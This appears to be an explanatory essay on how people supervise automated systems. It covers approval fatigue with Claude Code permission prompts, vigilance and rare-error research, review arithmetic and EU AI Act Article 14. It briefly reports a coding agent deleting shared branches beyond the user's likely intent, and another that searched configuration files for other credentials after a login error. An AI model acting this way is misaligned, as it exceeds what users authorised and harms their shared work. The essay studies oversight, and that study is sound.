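# Human oversight of automated systems: whether supervisors can audit machine decisions without slowing them down

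## What it means to supervise an automated system

Human oversight of an automated system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Power stations, airlines and hospitals depend on it, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, and considers it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. A person's presence alone does not meet that definition. Organisations automate largely to work faster than people can, but every check by a person loses some of that speed. The practical question is whether a supervisor, meaning anyone responsible for watching, checking or stopping an automated system, can catch its errors without slowing it to a human pace.

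A coding agent, such as Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its user's computer to carry out a task. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the program waits for the user's approval before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A user who read that command before it ran could have refused it.

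Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they do push back when they stop to read, though people also reject harmless plans as a matter of taste. Anthropic concluded that many users were approving commands by reflex, and supported this with an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous command. In August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new sessions for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a machine checker reviews the agent's commands in the user's place. A machine checker is software that inspects another system's actions and allows, blocks or escalates them.

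### Where the person stands

The supervisor of an automated system oversees its machine logic, which is the written rules, code or trained model that turns inputs into outputs. In a benefits office, this may be a few pages of eligibility rules that a lawyer can read. In Claude Code, it is mostly a trained language model, whose behaviour nobody can determine just by inspecting its parts, surrounded by ordinary code that controls when a prompt appears.

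A human in the loop must approve an action before the system can take it. A Claude Code user in Manual mode is in the loop as a reviewer, a supervisor who approves or rejects individual outputs or actions. A human on the loop watches the system act on its own and can intervene. A person can also be outside the loop, setting aims and limits beforehand and examining results later. An auditor works outside the loop, examining a system's rules, code, records or results apart from its live operation.

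Much of this vocabulary passed through the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013), a campaigning organisation, describes an on-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and uses force under an operator who can stop the attack, and an out-of-the-loop weapon as one that does so with no human input. It also counts some weapons with a nominal operator as effectively out of the loop, because the supervision is so limited. In other automated systems too, whether a person is on the loop depends on what they can do in the time available, not on their job title or a written policy.

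Writers define these terms differently. The 2019 ethics guidelines of a European Union expert group, as the law firm Kramer Levin summarises them, count a person as "in the loop" if they can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. This is looser than requiring approval, but the guidelines still treat it as often impossible or undesirable. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) describes developers as "on the loop" when they build and manage the process in which agents work, which is closer to being outside the loop.

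People also shift from one form of supervision to another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

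One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed, but goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. With four sessions open, he is watching at most one, so he is only nominally on the loop for the other three.

### Notice, understand, decide, act

Every supervisor of an automated system must notice that something may be wrong, understand what it is, decide whether to step in, and act. Each step takes time, and each can fail while the other three work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described failures at all four steps in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks.

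Supervisors can miss faults because they get bored. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 onwards, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. Understanding a process takes time too. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who answers a sudden alarm has had no such preparation.

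Deciding whether to override the computer is hard for a different reason. If a company installed it because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the operator has little reason to trust their own answer over the computer's. Taking control is also hard without practice. A once-skilled operator who has only watched for a long time may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target.

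A permission prompt in a coding agent stops the program and displays the command, so the user knows there is something to look at and can refuse the command with one keystroke. The user still has to understand it, which in the case of the branches means knowing what else is on the shared server, and decide whether to allow it.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, cite Sterz and colleagues' view that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. The person must have the means to intervene (causal power); know enough to recognise a risk and reduce it (epistemic access); be able to control their own conduct, which fatigue can prevent (self-control); and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). An official who sees that a decision is wrong but has no authority to change it lacks causal power, and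 so can't oversee effectively even if the other three conditions are met. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control in such cases, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

The total time for the four steps affects each arrangement differently. With a person in the loop, the machine waits through all four steps, so supervision causes delay. With a person on the loop, the machine keeps going, so supervision does not prevent what it does between the error and the intervention. If the harm is complete before the supervisor finishes the fourth step, the supervisor cannot prevent it, however alert they are. Supervision is also limited by how many decisions one person can get through at a given speed.

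### Before, during and after

Faas and colleagues also distinguish between oversight at design time, run time and inspection time. Before releasing a coding agent, a company can test it with simulated attacks and forbid certain commands outright. While the agent runs, the user answers its prompts or watches it work. Afterwards, the user can compare the changed files with earlier versions saved by version control software.

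Gaube and colleagues describe similar layers of oversight in a hospital. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer tracks the tool's results over many patients and retrains it if they drift, and a compliance officer can use patients' reports to order retraining. The designer's work need not slow the live system, but it cannot help a patient whom the tool has already misdiagnosed.

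In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) think that much of the burden of supervising AI agents cannot be moved out of live operation. Developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so no tester can list all the sequences of actions in advance, and people have to judge an agent's conduct while it runs.

In Anthropic's autonomy study, researchers used the company's own model to classify nearly a million agent actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is roughly right, people could in principle repair most mistakes afterwards. But somebody has to discover a mistake before repairing it, later work may already depend on it, and 0.8% still amounts to many irreversible actions when agents take a very large number of them.

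### Two early statements of the problem

The worry about speed is older than any of these systems. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised it in a December 1959 lecture, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He disputed the assumption that because people made the machine, they can always interfere with it or change its policy.

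Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but nothing guarantees that they will understand it in time. Over a limited range, machines act far faster than people, so criticism of what they do may arrive long after it could have made a difference. People may be too slow to control them, just as a driver may react too late to avoid a wall. His one working example was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training.

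Wiener also saw that a supervisor who can switch a machine off still needs timely information to control it. He compared a supervisor without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because he can no longer sense the position of his body. The problem arises whenever the machine acts faster than information reaches the supervisor, so the delay can be much longer than milliseconds. In another of Wiener's illustrations, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

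Bainbridge argues that the supervisor, whom Wiener considered too slow, also loses the skill needed to take over. Her central irony is that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, including taking over when things go wrong. Manual skill fades without use, and so does knowledge of the process, which people build up only by acting and seeing what follows. Operators tend to have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual. She noted a concern that the plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the greatest spending on training.

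Bainbridge argued that when designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. This argument is convincing when checking a decision means making it again, but some checks take much less effort. For example, a supervisor doesn't have to reproduce a coding agent's reasoning to see that a command deletes shared work.

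Her remedies included a period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. She also observed that if a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace the person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient.

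### From a single score to a stream of actions

For decades, reviewers typically judged whether a single output, such as a risk score, was correct. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this task grew. Chatbots produced long texts with no single right answer to compare them against. Agents added intermediate material: reasoning traces, tool choices, tool inputs, revised plans, and exchanges with other software. This material arrives faster than a person can meaningfully review it.

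The reviewer's position changed too, since the person supervising the agent usually also wants the job done. Passi and Singh (2026) add in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a user who sets a goal leaves the agent room to choose the means, and that a small mistake can spread through several connected systems.

Prompting a supervisor to approve each command is a poor way to oversee an agent, because a step can look reasonable by itself but be wrong given what came before it. Anthropic's engineers describe an agent that met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials to use. Programmers routinely read configuration files, so a supervisor would recognise the purpose of this search only if they remembered the error and what the user had authorised.

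Two habits of mind make supervision less effective. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many routine requests in a row. They need different remedies because fatigue builds up over a run of cases, while a reviewer can show automation bias on the very first one. Cutting the number of prompts should reduce fatigue, but there is no reason to expect it to make reviewers defer less to the machine.

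The 97% approval rate is not enough to distinguish the two from each other, or either from sound judgement. The settings that users choose are better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some time switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about a type of command. Some of them will have had good reasons, but a majority had opted out of approving at least some commands that the system was designed to ask them about.

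There are four main views on the role people should play in supervising an automated system. The first is that a person must decide before the system acts, at least when the stakes are highest, as Human Rights Watch (2013) insisted for life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. The second, held by sceptics of the first, is that required human review gives false assurance because it names reviewers as responsible for decisions they cannot really check. The third is that people should set limits in advance for software to enforce, such as a maximum order size, and keep a control that stops the system immediately. The fourth is that other machines, which can keep up, should check individual actions, while people handle the cases those machines escalate.

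## How speed, volume and rare errors limit a supervisor

The same arithmetic limits all four views on where to place human supervisors. Five calculations show how many decisions a supervisor can check, how much harm happens before they step in, and when checking improves results. All five use an invented benefits agency whose software decides 6,000 claims an hour, eight hours a day. Psychology also matters, because people are bad at spotting rare errors and a good system makes few.

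### Capacity

If a reviewer needs two minutes to read a claim properly, the 6,000 claims the software processes each hour take 200 hours to read. The agency therefore needs 200 reviewers working without breaks. If it has only 20, and every claim must pass through one of them, they have 12 seconds for each claim.

The agency could instead let its 20 reviewers take the full two minutes on each claim. They would finish 600 claims an hour while the queue grew by 5,400. After the first day, 43,200 claims would be waiting, and clearing them would take nine days even if no new ones arrived. That figure is the backlog divided by the rate at which claims leave the queue. In a steady queue, the same division gives the average delay, a result called Little's law.

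*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review of AI output, sets out when a review backlog stays limited. If the load never exceeds capacity by more than a total of B cases over any run of periods, the backlog never rises more than B above its starting level, so a short surge has a limited effect. If the long-run average load exceeds capacity, the backlog grows without bound. When demand keeps growing at a constant percentage and capacity does not grow, the share of cases that people review shrinks towards zero. The agency's 20 reviewers can read 10% of claims this year. If claims doubled every year, they could read only 1.25% three years from now.

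Waits become long well before reviewers reach capacity, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook queue, a reviewer who can handle 30 cases an hour returns each case after an average of 10 minutes when 24 arrive each hour, 20 minutes when 27 arrive, and an hour when 29 arrive. An organisation that wants quick answers from its reviewers has to leave them idle some of the time.

*Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that either does tasks itself or checks an AI system's attempts, and finds that AI help can reduce the average human time per task while increasing the average wait. Uneven review times are enough to cause this. If 24 cases an hour arrive at random and each takes the reviewer exactly two minutes, the average wait before review is four minutes. If AI help cuts 95% of cases to one minute, but the other 5% take 16 minutes because the reviewer has to fix a bad draft, the average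 review time falls to 1.75 minutes and the average wait rises to about nine minutes.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer. Above that load, the organisation must slow the system down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. The framework also suggests letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions so that fewer cases reach people. If an organisation does none of this, its reviewers will probably cope by reading faster, without anyone having decided that the shorter review time is enough.

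### Delay

If a system with a person on the loop does harm at a steady rate, the total harm is that rate multiplied by the time the supervisor takes to notice, understand, decide and act.

Suppose a faulty update makes the agency's software wrongly refuse one claim in ten, or 10 a minute. The supervisor takes 20 minutes to notice the rise in refusals, 30 to find the cause, 8 to decide that stopping the software is justified and 2 to stop it. By then it has wrongly refused 600 people. A stop control that worked instantly would have spared only 20 of them, while an alarm that halved the time to notice would have spared 100. If nobody watches the refusal rate and the agency learns of the fault from complaints five working days later, the software will have wrongly refused at least 24,000 people.

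If the software ran ten times as fast, the supervisor would have to complete all four steps in six minutes to keep the number at 600. Automated share trading is a severe case of the same problem, since losses can mount in far less than six minutes. Gaube and colleagues add that warning signs may reach supervisors late or be scattered across several systems, which lengthens the first two steps however alert the supervisor is.

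Multiplying the rate of harm by the length of the delay gives the total harm only when the rate is steady. It doesn't work for a single command that deletes shared work. When later decisions build on earlier wrong ones, the rate rises, and the last minutes of delay do more harm than the first.

### When review reduces errors

Reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions, so adding them can make results worse. Whether it does depends on three rates. Call the machine's error rate e. The catch rate, c, is the share of the machine's errors that the check stops. The false override rate, s, is the share of its correct outputs that the check wrongly stops or changes. If every caught error becomes a correct decision, the errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

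error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

Review lowers the overall error rate only if c/s is greater than (1 − e)/e, where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides. For a machine that is wrong 2% of the time, c must be more than 49 times s.

A machine with a 2% error rate gets 200 of 10,000 claims wrong and 9,800 right. A reviewer who catches half of the errors corrects 100 of them. If the same reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions, that adds 196 errors and brings the total to 296, or 2.96%, so the agency would have done better without the reviewer. If the false override rate is 0.5%, the reviewer adds only 49 errors and the total falls to 149, or 1.49%. A manager could easily fail to tell these two reviewers apart, since one leaves 98% of correct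 decisions alone and the other 99.5%.

A simpler version of the same test is that review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The first reviewer was right in 100 of 296 overrides, and the second in 100 of 149. An auditor could therefore check a sample of overrides to learn whether review is helping, without knowing how often the machine errs. But even the second reviewer takes 333 hours to read 10,000 claims at two minutes each and removes a net 51 errors, which is about six and a half hours of work per error.

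The two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. If a wrong override does harm F and a missed error does harm M, a reviewer reduces total harm only if the ratio c/s exceeds (1 − e)/e multiplied by F/M. Suppose a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, because it leaves a family without money while a wrong override causes a short delay. The threshold then falls from 49 to 4.9, and even the first reviewer is worth having. If a wrong override counts as one unit of harm, that reviewer cuts the total from 2,000 units to 1,196. If a wrong override instead does ten times as much harm as a missed error, the threshold is 490, and neither reviewer comes near it.

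With equal costs, a better machine demands a better reviewer:

| Machine's error rate | c/s must exceed | Highest useful false override rate at a 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.005% |

If 0.1% of a system's decisions are wrong and a reviewer catches half of them, the reviewer fixes one decision in 2,000. Review then adds errors overall if the reviewer wrongly changes more than about one in 2,000 correct decisions. An agency that improves its software but keeps the same reviewers may therefore reach a point where they add more errors than they remove.

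### The trade-off between catching and overriding

A reviewer who flags outputs on weaker evidence catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates this choice from the reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct outputs. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before saying that something is wrong. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how different errors and correct outputs look to the reviewer. A reviewer can catch more errors and override fewer correct outputs only if sensitivity rises, for example because they have more time or better information. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, in which people gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene.

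The theory also implies that when errors are rare, a reviewer may have to let most of them through to keep total mistakes to a minimum. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2, and assume the usual equally wide bell curves for errors and correct outputs. If half of the machine's outputs are wrong, the criterion that leaves the fewest mistakes gives a catch rate of 84% and a false override rate of 16%. If only 2% are wrong, the best criterion for the same reviewer gives a catch rate of 17% and a false override rate of 0.16%. The reviewer then misses five errors in six, because a laxer criterion would catch more errors but add an even larger number of false overrides. Review lowers the error rate only from 2% to 1.8%.

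If missing an error is ten times as bad as making a wrong override, reviewers using the best criterion catch 58% of errors and override 3.6% of correct decisions. They make about three wrong overrides for every right one. An organisation that wants its reviewers to catch most of the rare errors has to accept this ratio and avoid penalising them for it.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators patrolling the Bay of Biscay kept missing German submarines, despite thorough training and an obvious motive to find them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943 and published his first results in 1948. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built to imitate a radar screen. For two hours, observers watched a clock-like hand move in regular steps around a plain white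 background, and had to report when it occasionally made a double jump. According to Gizmodo, the hand moved every second and made about 12 double jumps per half-hour, so fewer than 1 step in 100 was a signal.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews from the US National Research Council, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Later studies found that at least half of it happens within the first 15 minutes, so the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited is, if anything, too long. Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

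*Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews experiments in which people detected fewer signals, and detected them more slowly, when uneventful background events came faster, even if the proportion of signals stayed the same. Irregular timing also made detection worse, because observers could no longer rest between events. A supervisor watching the log of a fast AI agent faces events that are both fast and irregular, and also has less time to read each line.

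Evidence is mixed on whether people's performance declines over time when they watch several things at once. In one experiment with three displays, performance began to decline with the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. A supervisor whose performance stays steady over a shift may therefore have been missing signals from the start.

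Psychologists still disagree about why observers detect fewer signals the longer they watch. In the early 1960s, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers grew more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that their sensitivity to signals dropped. An early suggestion was that slow displays mainly make observers more reluctant to report, while fast ones also reduce sensitivity, but Klein and Feltmate note that recent work has challenged the evidence for falling sensitivity. Lapses of attention can resemble both changes in the data, because an observer who has temporarily stopped looking reports nothing. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, the most recent studies support a combination of greater reluctance to report and lapses of attention. That would make the decline easier to treat, since breaks and changes in routine can restore attention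 but cannot make a faint signal clearer.

### Rare errors

Observers could miss Mackworth's signals by looking away, but a claim on a reviewer's screen or a permission prompt in a coding agent stays until the person deals with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction for breast screening, where radiologists study each image for as long as they choose and only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. People also miss rare targets in this kind of task.

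In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in computer displays that somewhat resembled luggage X-rays. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" give up each search sooner.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many people who miss rare targets have seen them but press the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 people to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Ten of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. People without the key missed 10% of tools when half of the displays contained one and 31% when 2% did. People with the key missed 4% and 10%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The finding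 is useful for designing review screens because a way to undo a hasty approval is easy to add. It applies best to fast, repetitive decisions, since people in the study took less than three seconds per display. A correction key also cannot help a reviewer who never saw the problem.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and again found an effect of rarity. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion became much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The optimal reviewer in the calculation above also became stricter. The shift was about as large in professionals as in novices. The true effect may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Few of the experiments used targets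 rarer than 1%, the range in which many automated systems operate.

The best evidence on very rare targets comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches from the game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players seem to adjust to the frequency of each item separately. If reviewers do the same, they may become good at catching a machine's common mistakes but still miss most of its unusual ones.

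Review can be useful even when reviewers miss many errors. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, searchers without a correction key missed 31% of the rare tools but falsely reported one in only 0.06% of the other displays. Their catch rate was more than 1,000 times their false alarm rate. When a machine errs in 2% of cases, review reduces errors if that ratio is above 49, and reviewers with the searchers' rates would cut errors to about 0.7%. Few reviewers of automated decisions can expect to match those rates, because a wrongly refused claim may look like any other claim, whereas a hammer among fruit is unmistakable once seen.

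Attempts to help people detect rare targets have mostly disappointed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that raised detection was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether each answer was right, and it also raised false alarms. Feedback also seems to work differently in these searches than in Mackworth's test. Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts in studies where searchers learned after every display whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Most reviewers at work get no such feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may exaggerate the problem for them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are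 primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute the misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. This lets an organisation estimate its reviewers' catch rate, which it otherwise has little idea of. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* studies a similar technique as a way to improve detection. Planting errors makes them seem more common than they are, which should make reviewers flag cases more readily, so that they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. The measured catch rate will probably be somewhat higher than the rate without planted errors, because reviewers miss a larger share of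 errors when errors are rare.

### Sampling

An agency that cannot read every claim can read a random sample. If a fault affects a share p of claims, the chance that a random sample of n claims includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault that affects one claim in 1,000, a sample of 100 has a 9.5% chance of including one, and a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 claims. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of including a fault that affects one claim in N requires a sample of about 3N.

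One auditor reading 30 claims an hour needs twelve and a half working days to get through 3,000. In that time the software decides 600,000 claims and gets about 600 wrong because of this fault. Twenty auditors could read the same sample in five hours, during which about 30 more people would receive a faulty decision. If an auditor recognises only half of the faulty claims they read, they need to read about 6,000 claims for the same 95% chance of finding one.

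Finding no instance of the fault in a sample of 3,000 claims suggests that it affects fewer than one in 1,000, but at this agency that could still mean almost 48 people a day.

Auditors can check far fewer claims if they know where to look. Suppose a fault affects only people with two part-time jobs, who make 1% of all claims, and that one in ten of their claims is faulty. A random sample of 29 claims from this group has a 95% chance of including a faulty one. An auditor who has read the software's rules and noticed that one of them handles second jobs oddly could choose this sample before seeing any results.

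### Two checks

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first missed, but usually a smaller share of them than of errors in general, because the errors that get past one person tend to be the difficult ones. If two reviewers each catch half of all errors and fail independently, a quarter of the errors get past both. But the second reviewer usually misses more than half of the errors that the first missed, so more than a quarter get past both.

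Suppose two reviewers work independently, and half of the machine's errors are easy to catch and half are hard. Each reviewer catches 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. Together they miss 4% of the easy errors and 64% of the hard ones, which is 34% of all errors. They would miss only 25% if each reviewer had a 50% chance of catching every error.

False overrides accumulate too. The good reviewer described earlier left 149 errors in 10,000 claims. Suppose a second reviewer with the same rates also reads every claim and can override decisions. If the two fail independently, they miss 50 errors and introduce 98, for a total of 148, so doubling the review staff removes only one error. If they struggle with the same hard cases, they miss 68 and introduce 98, and the total of 166 is worse than with one reviewer. A second reviewer who checked only the first one's 149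 overrides would have far less to read and could reverse some of the 49 wrong ones, but wouldn't catch the errors the first reviewer missed.

How independent a second look is from the first depends on why people miss things. When people search for a letter T among letter Ls, they miss 5 to 10% of targets in plain view. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, report that missing a target once tended not to change the chance of missing it again in the same display. For errors like these, a second look is nearly as useful as an independent one, even from the same person. *Errors in visual search* found that when targets were hard to see, people tended to miss the same ones repeatedly, and drawing attention to those targets helped to some extent. By analogy, a second reviewer should help catch slips of attention, but catching errors that are hard to recognise should require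 different information or a different method of checking.

Two people doing the same job work under the same conditions, and both know that errors are rare. Wolfe and colleagues had two people search together, one of seven remedies they tried, and it did not increase the detection of rare targets.

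## The view that a person must decide before the system acts

People who want a person to decide before a system acts may want a reviewer even if the reviewer adds 96 errors to every 10,000 claims, because they care about things an error rate doesn't measure. They think anyone facing a serious decision should have a person who can listen to them, make an exception, answer for the outcome and hear a complaint about it, even if it takes longer.

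### Reasons, mercy and responsibility

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, give the example of a student who keeps failing exams. A system that applied one standard to everybody would fail the student. A teacher who talked to them might discover an undiagnosed learning disability, or that they look after their siblings, and could extend a deadline or set a different kind of assessment. Similarly, a benefits claimant might miss a deadline because she was in hospital. Software that refused her claim would be applying its rules correctly, so a check of its accuracy would find no error, but an official with some discretion might let the claim through.

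The argument from dignity is that how a decision is made matters even if the outcome would be the same. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report on autonomous weapons that a person should decide whether to use lethal force and take responsibility for the deaths that result. On this view, a machine wrongs the person it kills if nobody considered whether that person should die, however accurate the machine is. Few decisions about loans or benefits are so grave, but a family has a milder version of the same complaint if it loses its income because of software and no official looked at its case.

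Corrêa and colleagues also argue from responsibility. Legal liability is meant to compensate victims and deter people from causing harm, and an AI system can neither pay compensation nor fear a penalty. If a doctor reviews and confirms an AI system's diagnosis, the patient has someone to hold accountable. This works only if the doctor had a real chance to spot any mistake. It also doesn't follow that the responsible person must approve each diagnosis, since the hospital or the manufacturer can also pay compensation, and a fine can deter either of them.

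Appeals raise the same difficulty because they usually come after the decision. Suppose the benefits agency's software refuses 600 of the 6,000 claims it handles each hour and approves the rest without review. Giving every refused claimant a half-hour hearing before the refusal took effect would occupy 300 officials. If the agency instead heard only appeals, and 5% of refused claimants appealed, it would need 15 officials. But appeals only help people who know they can appeal and are able to, and a household may go without money while it waits. After a deportation or a missile strike, an appeal may be useless. The case for a person deciding first is therefore strongest when nobody can undo the harm.

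The argument from mercy is now weaker, at least as a claim about what only people can do. Corrêa and colleagues call empathy a distinctly human trait, but a language model can now read a claimant's letter about her stay in hospital and recommend an exception. The arguments from responsibility and appeal have weakened less, because the model still can't be held accountable if someone challenges that exception.

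### Meaningful human control

A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is formally in the loop, but opponents of autonomous weapons wanted more than that, and many came to call it "meaningful human control". Corrêa and colleagues cite a report, adopted in 2021, in which the European Parliament insisted that people must always be able to exert such control over AI-enabled weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had defined the idea more exactly in 2018, with two conditions.

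Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, a weapon should hold fire when its target surrenders, because its commander would then have a reason not to shoot. Their tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one of its designers or operators who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

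Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A reviewer with 12 seconds for each claim probably fails the tracing condition, because she can't understand what she is approving. Software that sent every late claim from a hospital patient to an official would respond to a reason for mercy, even though nobody read the other claims. Those who want a person to decide first can answer that a person can respond to reasons the software's designers didn't foresee. That is a good argument for having people decide unusual cases, but it is much less persuasive for the routine claims that make up most of the queue. Somebody or something still has to separate the unusual claims from the routine ones.

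### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mostly aims to make it possible for people to supervise high-risk AI systems, and only one of its five paragraphs makes a system's user wait for a person's approval. High-risk systems include AI in some regulated products and AI for listed uses such as education, credit scoring and public services. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the consolidated wording as of 27 July 2026 and marks no changes to the article.

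Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

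Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must make possible for supervisors, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Point | What the supervisor must be able to do | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the software handles second jobs badly, and watch for a jump in refusals |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a refusal may be wrong even if it looks authoritative |
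| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what a fraud score of 70 means |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Grant a claim that the software refused |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Halt all decisions without losing the claims in progress |

A supervisor with these five abilities could notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. But an agency could provide them all by putting one person on the loop to watch the totals, with the power to stop the software. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or reading time, and no limit on how long a stop may take.

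Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that point (b) is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The provision requires only that supervisors be able to stay aware of the bias, and they see a considerable risk that providers will respond with little more than a warning notice. They also point out the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people trust an algorithm less than a person even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. A provider worried only about automation bias might display doubts beside its outputs and so encourage reviewers to override correct ones. When the machine is rarely wrong, even a low false override rate can cancel the benefit of review. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's one-sided wording may reflect a choice to accept some human error to keep people, rather than machines, in charge.

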